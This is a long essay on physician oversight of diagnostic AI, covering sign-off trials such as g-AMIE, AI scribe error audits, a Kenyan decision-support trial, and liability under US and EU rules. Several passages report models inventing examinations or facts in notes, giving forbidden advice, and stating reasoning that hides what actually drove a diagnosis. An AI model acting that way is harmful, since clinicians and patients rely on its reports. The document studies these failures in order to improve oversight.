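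With the leading commercial models, the doctor can't edit the original chain of thought because the companies don't release it, and editing a summary only adds text to the conversation. In the embolism case, the doctor could instead start a new conversation and enter the missing finding, that a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis, without mentioning the earlier answer or the desired scan. The earlier answer then couldn't influence the new one, though the finding itself still could.

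## Physician sign-off and the passage of AI reasoning into the record

Starting a new conversation only works if a doctor is working on the case alongside the model. In some arrangements, the AI interviews the patient and drafts an assessment without a doctor, and a physician later reads the draft and decides whether it takes effect. This formal approval is called sign-off. The physician who signs may never have spoken to the patient, and the approved text goes into the medical record, where other clinicians and software will rely on it.

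### How g-AMIE separates the interview from the advice

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version of Google's AMIE designed for delayed review, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They based the arrangement on how experienced doctors oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who treat patients but in many places work under a physician's supervision.

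The system, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, begins by taking a broad medical history. When it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, it asks questions that could help distinguish between the possible diagnoses and updates the list after each reply. It then summarizes what the patient has told it, invites corrections, and explains that a physician will see the transcript. The patient doesn't see the list of diagnoses.

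During the interview, g-AMIE may not give individualized medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. Worried patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give advice even when its instructions forbid it. A second component, the guardrail agent, therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, up to three times per turn.

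After the interview, another component writes a SOAP note, a standard note with four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and examination findings), Assessment and Plan. It writes the two factual parts first and infers the other two from them. In the embolism case, the D-dimer value would appear under Objective and "embolism excluded" under Assessment. The component also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.

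The physician reviews all this on a screen that the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The reviewer can check the note against the transcript, but the transcript contains only answers to questions that g-AMIE asked. The screen also shows the AI's conclusion from the start and doesn't prompt reviewers to record their own.

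### Whether the reviewers improved the drafts

In a test of the arrangement, patient actors played 60 scenarios by text chat, each one separately with g-AMIE, a primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The control groups were 20 early-career physicians, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who followed the same rule against giving advice and wrote their own notes. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had conducted the interview. Another 19 physicians, who had the correct answers, rated the results.

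| | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualized advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favorably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

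g-AMIE with a reviewer did best, but the reviewer doesn't seem to have been the reason. Reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's differential diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13, and made no difference in 43. Edits to the clinicians' drafts tended to help. Vedadi and colleagues note that this difference could be regression toward the mean, since a strong draft has more room to get worse than a weak one. The difference also fits the earlier arithmetic on checking an accurate model.

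The raters approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3 percent they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7 percent they thought there was too little information to send one. They approved of even fewer decisions about the control groups' drafts, 40.0 percent for one group and 28.3 percent for the other.

Reviewers found a clinically significant reason to edit about 40 percent of the sections, most often the plan, where they added tests or moved the patient to more urgent care. They also shortened g-AMIE's long notes. They were better at correcting facts than at improving diagnoses. One draft described gallbladder inflammation as less likely because it left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misreported details, which they could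 check against the transcript.

One common way to shorten a note was to delete the justification for the differential diagnosis. This makes the note quicker to read, but the next doctor can't see which step led to the conclusion.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took around 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The two figures come from different studies, and most doctors don't see patients by text chat. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. In interviews afterwards, seven reviewers said that the editing was mentally demanding and that they wanted options beyond the two they had, such as calling the patient, ordering a test or sending an ambulance.

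Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge the trial's limits. The workflow suited an AI and was unfamiliar to the clinicians, who had no training in it, so the results probably underestimate what clinicians can do. The reviewers had no training either. The patients were actors, the scenarios had known answers, and text can't convey everything a doctor notices in person. Reviewers and raters may also have had different purposes, because some reviewers edited for billing or for the next clinician. These limits are good reasons not to conclude that sign-off makes diagnoses worse in practice, but the trial does cast doubt on the assumption that an experienced physician's edits make a draft safer.

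### A physician watching every conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE in a real primary care clinic in Boston, under much closer supervision. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients which diagnoses were possible and presented these as topics to discuss with their doctor. A physician therefore watched each chat live through a shared screen and spoke with the patient afterwards to correct any errors.

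The supervisor had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, the AI caused serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Of 114 patients who began, 100 finished, and the supervisors stopped none of the conversations for these reasons. They did make remarks to three patients. They asked one about symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained to another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim to the third that a past operation was still to come.

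There were no stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 percent. The study excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints, and anyone clinic staff had already judged to need emergency care. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching.

For the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, the researchers compared AMIE's list with the diagnosis in the chart eight weeks later. The list included that diagnosis in 90 percent of cases and ranked it first in 56 percent. Raters who didn't know the source found AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses similar in quality, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had advantages, including access to the patient's record and AMIE's transcript, and a physical examination when the visit was in person.

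AMIE's first diagnosis therefore differed from the final one in 43 cases without any supervisor stopping the chat. This shows that live supervision of this kind guards against immediate danger but does not check the diagnosis. It was not a failure of supervision, because a doctor was about to see these patients anyway.

Clinicians were supposed to check the diagnosis at the appointment, but in 16 of 60 completed surveys (27 percent) they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. Clinicians returned surveys for only 61 percent of visits, so the share across all visits could be higher or lower. Staff had to email the documents, and Brodeur and colleagues expect a connection to the record system to help.

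The researchers withheld AMIE's reasoning traces from the clinicians because they were too long to read before a visit. They also found that AMIE grew more confident during a conversation whether or not its diagnosis was right. They conclude that giving clinicians the traces probably wouldn't improve diagnosis. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A trace could help someone find an error even if its stated confidence is useless.

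The study also shows how AI reasoning can enter the record and then seem to be confirmed by it. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment without a diagnostic test, and many of those clinicians had probably read AMIE's list. If the list influenced them, that influence would partly explain why their diagnoses matched it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in this group than among patients with a confirmatory test, though easier cases could also explain the difference.

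Continuous supervision requires a physician for the whole conversation, so it saves no physician time. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan, where a physician must rate each of a chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. They argue that even this arrangement limits how many patients the system can serve.

### Errors in notes that AI drafts

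AI already drafts many notes for doctors who do see the patient. An AI scribe writes the note from the audio of the consultation, and the doctor edits and signs it. Writing notes is simpler than diagnosis, but scribes produce much of the text that later diagnoses depend on.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) was an early large study of errors in AI-written notes. Doctors compared 450 notes with the consultation transcripts, sentence by sentence. Of the sentences in the notes, 1.47 percent had no basis in the transcripts. Of the sentences in the transcripts, 3.45 percent were clinically relevant but missing from the notes.

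Even these low rates add up, because a note has about 29 sentences. The doctors judged 84 of the invented sentences and 286 of the omissions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. That is almost one serious invention for every five notes and nearly two serious omissions for every three notes. Serious inventions were most common in the plan. The figures combine 18 experimental setups, some much worse than others. In one, a chain-of-thought prompt had the model first break the transcript into separate facts. That setup produced 25 serious inventions in 25 notes, compared with 4 in an earlier setup without that step.

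In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, assessed AI-drafted notes of their own visits in 2024. The newest audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and clinicians rechecked a sample of the errors that were not refuted.

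| | Notes | Who checked | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 | Pairs of doctors with the transcript | 1.47% of note sentences invented, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | The physician who saw the patient | Omissions in 18.0% of notes, inventions in 11.5%, an error with a risk of serious harm in 5.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | Two AI models with the transcript | At least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of notes, omissions in 15.4% |

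The table does not establish a trend, because results like these depend on the checker's instructions. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same suspected errors with a more lenient instruction, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the notes in their sample contained a failure. A hospital comparing two products needs to know that the same checker, with the same instructions, assessed both.

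The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. Two of the three scribes documented physical examinations during telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note described the patient's rash under "physical examination". The patient may well have described the rash accurately, but a later doctor will take the entry for a clinician's observation and give it too much weight.

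### From a signed note to the next diagnosis

A doctor who remembers the visit can recognize an invented sentence. An omission is harder to catch because, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out, the doctor has to notice that something is missing and reconstruct it from memory. Errors outside the doctor's specialty may also be easy to miss. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes one that cardiologists did catch, in which a patient talked about past cancer treatment and the draft advised the patient to continue chemotherapy.

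Physicians in the Davis pilot edited lightly, changing a median of 9 percent of the words and leaving 14.9 percent of notes untouched. The amount of editing doesn't establish how carefully a physician checked a note. Physicians found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the drafts they assessed, so they may leave a note unedited after reading it carefully, and the g-AMIE trial showed that heavy editing doesn't guarantee a good check. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the share of unedited notes, which is a simple way to notice that doctors are reading less closely.

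In the embolism case, suppose a draft says "pulmonary embolism excluded by normal D-dimer" and the doctor signs it. Two days later the patient, still breathless, sees another doctor. The record contains a conclusion under a physician's name, and the second doctor cannot tell from it that a model wrote the conclusion or that nobody estimated the risk first. If this doctor asks another model for help, that model receives the conclusion as part of the patient's history. Models in the earlier experiments readily adopted a clinician's diagnoses, and one that built on its own wrong impressions never recovered.

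More readers don't necessarily solve this. If the signer and two later readers each had the 15.8 percent detection rate of the junior clinicians in the hallucination study, and noticed errors independently, about 60 percent of false statements would get past all three. Later readers are probably less able to catch errors than the signer, because they weren't at the visit and may not have the transcript.

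*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* gives direct evidence that AI scribes can carry earlier errors into the record. In its simulated visits, an interpreter made 20 mistakes, of which one scribe copied 11 into the note and the other 12. The scribes repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in the clinician's, probably because they could also draw on what the clinician had originally said. A scribe that has only the faulty version has nothing to correct it with, and the same is true of a model that reads only the signed note.

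### A trial that looked for copying

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that doctors copy an AI's assessment into their own notes. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients first talked to PreA, a chatbot that took a history and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The average consultation fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA by themselves.

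The researchers then tested whether a classifier could identify from the doctors' notes which patients had used PreA, and it did about as well as chance. They also found no significant differences in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, and call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content.

The evidence is weaker than that, because the test looks for a difference between groups of notes, and a doctor who copies a common, correct diagnosis produces the same note as a doctor who works it out. Many notes also had little to classify. PreA's reports agreed with the doctors' notes on the same patients' diagnoses in 66.7 percent of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7 percent. In the rest, close to three in ten, the doctor had written no diagnosis. When the doctor did write one, it matched PreA's at least 92 percent of the time.

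That agreement could mean the cases were straightforward or that the doctors followed PreA. The researchers could have separated the two by having the control patients use PreA as well and hiding the reports from their doctors, much as the Spanish study of a real-time assistant hid the assistant's suggestions. Doctors spent only about 15 seconds on each report, which is enough to pick up a suggested diagnosis but hardly enough to check the reasoning behind it. The trial makes it unlikely that doctors copied unusual content wholesale, but it can't show how often a wrong step passed from a report into a note.

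Tao and colleagues suggest that future systems could use the reports to help fill in the blank notes. Raters scored the reports much higher than the doctors' notes, so the records would probably become more complete, but they would also contain far more text that no doctor had written.

### What happened to patients in Kenya

These results all concern notes and diagnoses, but the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks clinicians' notes, measured patient outcomes. The tool showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without it.

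The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death. The doctors who judged each case didn't know which group the patient was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

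After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Adjustment may reverse the direction because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without. Neither result shows a clear effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true result lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

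Reviewers rated notes more highly when clinicians had the tool, with the odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of better care. But the software let clinicians copy parts of the AI's advice into the note, so some of the improvement may come from the model's writing. A reviewer who reads a well-reasoned diagnosis can't tell whether the clinician worked it out or pasted it in. The same problem may affect *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study in the same clinics, which reported 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool.

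Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public reports that a clinician named Njeri credited the tool with helping her catch a child's condition she would normally have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

The modest effect may be partly due to how clinicians handled the most serious warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28.4 percent. In this setting, clinicians seem to have lost more by disregarding good advice than by accepting bad advice. In addition, most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room to reduce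 a failure rate of 2 percent.

### What the record should keep

The copied text in Kenya, the deleted justifications in the g-AMIE trial and the charts in the Boston study all leave a later reader unable to tell who produced a statement or what it was based on. A signature on the note identifies who approved the whole note, which matters for responsibility, but it doesn't identify who wrote each step of the reasoning.

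*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to preserve the links between steps, using a system that ties each proposed treatment to the conditions it depends on and the findings that would change it. Physicians who used the system on written cases produced plans that scored 12.9 points higher out of 100 than plans made without help. The score measured whether a plan contained the required content, so nobody yet knows whether the format helps a later reader find a wrong step.

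For the sentence in the embolism case, a record on these lines might keep:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Pulmonary embolism excluded |
| Written by | Language model, with its version and the time |
| Stated basis | D-dimer 410 micrograms per litre, from the laboratory |
| Valid only if | Chance of embolism before the test is below 50 percent |
| Clinician's estimate of that chance | None recorded |
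| Approved by | Name of the physician and time; wording unchanged |

The empty estimate is the most useful entry because it shows the second doctor which step nobody did. The software already has much of the rest when it drafts the note. The software version may be an exception, since Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three scribes they audited. Without one, a hospital that finds an error can't tell which other notes might contain it.

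The record should also keep the draft from before the physician's edits. Comparing the two versions would show whether the physician introduced, removed or missed an error, and would let a hospital repeat the g-AMIE comparison on its own patients. If there is a recording or transcript, linking each statement in the record to the relevant passage would expose any documented examination that never took place. Keeping recordings reduces patients' privacy, so a hospital might store them only for a limited time.

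These details don't have to lengthen the note, which reviewers already found tiring to read, because the software can hide them until someone selects the sentence. The reason the model stated may differ from what produced its answer, and a time stamp can't prove that the physician thought about the step. But the software can pass the same fields to the next model along with the sentence, so that the next model receives "embolism excluded" as another model's conclusion with a missing condition rather than as an established fact about the patient.

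## Who answers for reasoning that was not checked

Suppose the doctor in the embolism case signs the note and sends the patient home, and two days later the patient collapses from a clot in her lungs. A good record would show that a model wrote "pulmonary embolism excluded" and that nobody estimated her risk before the test, but it wouldn't settle who was at fault.

When an unchecked step in the reasoning harms a patient, it helps to ask separately who had a duty to check it, who must explain the decision to the patient and the licensing board, and who pays for the harm. The answers can differ. A hospital may pay for the mistake of a doctor it employs, but only the doctor can lose a medical license. The developer may owe the patient nothing, even if it was best placed to find the fault. US regulation is also divided. DiMe's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era* points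 out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI tools but not the practice of medicine.

### Three views of who is responsible

The licensing boards place the heaviest duty on the doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents 71 US boards, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Its policy on AI isn't binding, but its members can discipline physicians. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. This is partly because the boards have authority over physicians but not over software.

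Under the policy, physicians should have a rationale whether or not they follow the AI. A physician who simply follows its recommendation may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. One who departs from it should document why, and the reason should generally be that following it would not have met that standard. The policy also calls for closer scrutiny of tools whose function is closer to practicing medicine, so a diagnostic model would receive more than a scheduling program.

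The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, also keeps judgment and accountability with the doctor. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), it argues that clinical judgment becomes more important as technology processes more of the information, but it also expects developers to build trustworthy products. The AMA is less definite than the boards about who should pay when a recommendation causes harm. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, it asks whether the burden should fall on the physician, the company that owns the algorithm or the people who built it.

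Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026) that relying on clinicians to review AI output moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it must document why and reassure the patient, and risks liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. They call it a fragile assumption that busy clinicians can care for patients and also reliably correct complex software. If they are right, developers and hospitals must do more of the checking before a doctor sees the output.

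Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman divide responsibility by task in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary, summarized in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. But they argue that deciding what to do next means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and often departing from the technically correct answer. In their view, someone must answer for that choice, and an AI can't because it has nothing to lose. They add a condition that the boards' policy lacks: a clinician owns a decision only while still reasoning about it and holding a stake in the outcome, so a doctor who signs without thinking does not own it.

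A more radical proposal would remove the clinician's check from some work. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a *JAMA* opinion piece co-written by Zeke Emanuel, a former White House adviser. The piece argues that AI already is or soon will be better than doctors at diagnosis, test selection and prescribing, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. His reply defends a role for doctors but leaves open whether their corrections do more harm than good. If they do for some task, a legal duty to review every answer would hurt patients, and compensation would have to depend on something other than who failed to check.

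### Whether anyone can answer for a step they could not check

A natural objection to the boards' view is that nobody can be responsible for what they couldn't check. Its premises are that people are responsible only for errors they could have prevented, and that doctors can't find the errors in a model's reasoning.

The first premise is convincing about blame, but not about every kind of responsibility. A surgeon whose equipment fails without warning has done nothing wrong, but still owes the patient an explanation and an attempt to put things right.

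The second premise is true of only some errors. In the thyroid experiments, a patient's sex influenced the model's diagnosis without appearing in its written reasoning. A doctor reading one answer couldn't discover that, but a developer who ran the model thousands of times could. With the D-dimer error, by contrast, the doctor could look up the rule's limits and was the only person who knew how strongly they suspected a clot.

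Many errors fall between these two, because the doctor could find them but has no time to look. If a proper check takes two minutes and a doctor sees 25 patients a day, checking takes 50 minutes a day. A hospital that buys the software to save time and schedules none of those minutes has in effect decided that most of the checks won't happen. If one of the skipped checks would have caught a harmful error, it would be unfair to blame only the doctor.

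The boards can answer the objection by saying that the physician chose to rely on the tool and is responsible for that choice, just as a driver who can't see the road is responsible for continuing to drive. This argument works well for a doctor who chooses to consult a chatbot, but it is weaker when the employer has built the model into the record system and expects everyone to use it.

The FSMB also makes a concession for "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex for people to understand. Physicians need not explain step by step how such a tool reached its recommendation, but they should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it did so and explain why following or ignoring the recommendation met the standard of care.

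The second demand is fair, but the first may be impossible to meet honestly. As Ashoo observes, the model also generates its explanation, so a physician may be reviewing a plausible story. A doctor could sincerely repeat the displayed steps to a licensing board and still be wrong about what produced the answer. A better rule would require the doctor to explain only why it was reasonable to act on the conclusion for this patient. In the embolism case, a good answer would be that her risk was low before the test and the D-dimer was normal, but the doctor couldn't truthfully say that.

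### Laboratory results and specialist advice

Doctors already act on a great deal of information they haven't checked. They accept a blood test result without rerunning the test and a cardiologist's advice without retracing the reasoning behind it. If that is acceptable, it may seem strange to require more checking for a language model.

| | Laboratory result | Specialist's advice | Language model's diagnosis |
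|---|---|---|---|
| What the doctor takes on trust | One measurement | Judgment within a field | Facts, rules and judgment in a single text |
| Grounds for trust | Control samples and known error rates | Training, license and past work | Average accuracy on other cases |
| Who else can answer for an error | The laboratory | The specialist | Possibly the developer or hospital |
| What the doctor still has to judge | What the result means for this patient | Whether the specialist had the relevant facts | Both of these, and whether the conclusion follows |

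The comparison with a laboratory holds in one important respect. Doctors trust a blood test because of evidence about how often it is wrong, and few could describe its chemistry. A model with an equally good record on patients with suspected embolism would deserve similar trust, even if nobody could follow its reasoning. But that record would cover only that task, and a general model's average score across many diseases is much weaker evidence for its answer about one of them.

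The comparison does not hold for inferences, because a doctor who trusts the laboratory's figure of 410 has no reason to trust every conclusion that someone draws from it. US device regulation can also direct scrutiny to the wrong step for this case. The FDA treats software that turns an assay's signal into a test result as a medical device, but software that interprets the result, which is where the mistake occurred in the embolism case, may escape device regulation.

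Specialist advice is closer to what a model provides, because it is also reasoning in prose and the stated reasons may not be what led to the conclusion. Ashoo argues that AI creates a special difficulty because it can combine correctly cited sources into a wrong conclusion, but specialists do this too. A good specialist would probably ask how likely a clot had seemed before the test, though a well-designed model could also prompt the clinician for that estimate.

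The firmer difference is that the specialist shares the responsibility. If a specialist wrongly advises against a scan, the patient and the licensing board can question a second licensed person, who usually has insurance. A model has neither a license nor money. Its share of the responsibility has to fall on the treating doctor, the hospital or the developer, and we can't determine which from the comparison with a specialist.

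### What US device law requires of the software

In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images or certain signals and patterns.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
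- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026. As it states in the introduction, such guidance contains recommendations and creates no enforceable duties, though the four criteria are law.

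The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring that a doctor can audit the reasoning. The FDA recommends several kinds of information for meeting it, and a displayed chain of thought could supply only some of them:

| What the FDA recommends providing | What a chain of thought could add |
|---|---|
| The intended users, patients and purpose | Nothing; this belongs in the product's labeling |
| The medical information the software uses | A partial list, which may omit things that influenced the answer |
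| How the developer built and tested the software, and on what data | Nothing reliable |
| How the logic applied to this patient | Its main contribution, if the steps are faithful |
| Missing or unexpected information | A warning, if the model noticed the gap |

A chain of thought is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to meet the criterion. The FDA gives the example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure. The software identifies the guideline behind the list, describes how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and shows whether any expected information was missing. A display of the D-dimer rule's 50 percent limit beside the doctor's own estimate would serve the same purpose for embolism, even if nobody knew what had happened inside the model.

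Another FDA example, which comes closer to requiring faithfulness, is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth criterion because the professional can't tell which inputs it considered, whether the test data resembled the patient, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. A fluent chain of reasoning could hide that last defect if it left out the influence of the patient's sex.

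The guidance also warns against information overload, so a company probably can't satisfy it by showing pages of raw reasoning. A short summary must still give the doctor enough to review the basis for the recommendation.

Urgency matters more than any of this in the embolism case. The FDA holds that software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in an FDA presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the agency used to consider urgency under the third criterion and now considers it under the fourth. For example, software that detects a possible stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, as is software that uses ECG reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack.

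By the same reasoning, software intended to rule out pulmonary embolism in emergency patients would very probably be a device, even if it explained the basis for its output well. The output "embolism excluded" also looks like a specific diagnostic conclusion, which fails the third criterion. In practice, the FDA makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate, but only if the software meets all the other criteria. A tool that lists possible diagnoses for non-urgent visits could more easily stay outside device regulation.

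The fourth criterion has an important weakness as a safeguard, because it concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not what clinicians do with it. The FDA recognizes automation bias and argues that urgency makes it worse. Yet in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians accepted planted errors even with more than twelve minutes per case. The guidance suggests that some developers may need usability testing. A demanding test would give clinicians recommendations with planted errors and count how many they caught. A high detection rate would be much better evidence of independent review than a display of the software's reasoning.

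The FDA is also considering a competency assessment for such products before sale, loosely modeled on how physicians train and qualify. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices describes this assessment, along with a risk framework that includes a rating of how independently the software acts, from only informing a clinician to working autonomously. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper proposes no policy change and leaves open whether existing law would allow these approaches. If the FDA adopted a similar approach, more of the checking would happen before the product reached doctors.

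### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the company that provides a high-risk system and the organization that uses it. Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

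These provisions do not specifically require a displayed chain of thought. A chain might help a doctor interpret the output, but a misleading one could make correct interpretation harder. In the embolism case, a summary that read "assessed clinical probability" would do this if the model had made no such assessment. A hospital that gave doctors no time to check could also struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support. The Act thus turns part of Toro-Tobon and colleagues' argument into law, though a human overseer remains at the end of the process.

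None of this applies yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that they were in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas the Act lists, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
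| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Most diagnostic software sold for medical use would fall under the later date. Lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, but the final compromise kept them subject to the high-risk requirements as well as the EU's device rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

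Some of the use that doctors describe could still fall outside the Act. EU law classifies software as a medical device by its maker's intended purpose. A general chatbot sold with no medical purpose doesn't become a medical device when a doctor consults it about a patient. The high-risk rules for devices don't apply to the company that sells it, and a hospital that doesn't know about the use can't assign anyone to oversee it.

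### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

Someone who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the care fell below the accepted standard and caused harm. AI complicates the first point, because jurors may treat the model's advice as evidence of what a reasonable doctor would have done. Owens reported in August 2026 that liability for AI errors remained largely unaddressed. Experiments in which mock jurors judge invented cases give some idea of how a jury might react.

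Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an early experiment in which 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios. In every scenario, an AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard drug dose, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

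Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that participants considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the physician had followed the AI. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected nonstandard advice gained no comparable protection, apparently because disregarding the AI counted against them even though providing standard care counted in their favor.

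In the embolism case, the guideline recommends a scan and the model's conclusion weighs against one. If a doctor ordered the scan and the patient had a serious reaction to it, the experiment suggests that jurors might hold the rejected advice against the doctor. However, a drug dose is easier to compare with a standard than a rule with a hidden condition is. Jurors might take "a normal D-dimer excludes embolism" for standard care until an expert witness explained the rule's limits.

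In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, people saw a radiologist who missed an abnormality as more liable if an AI had found it (described in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). They saw the radiologist as less liable when they also learned how accurate the AI was.

Accuracy figures could help a radiologist in court. Suppose an AI flags 100 of every 1,000 scans and only 20 of those 100 patients have a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag would be right four times out of five. Without those figures, a juror knows only that the AI flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. A hospital that measures its software's error rates would have this evidence. If the model is very accurate, though, the same evidence could make a doctor who overruled it look worse.

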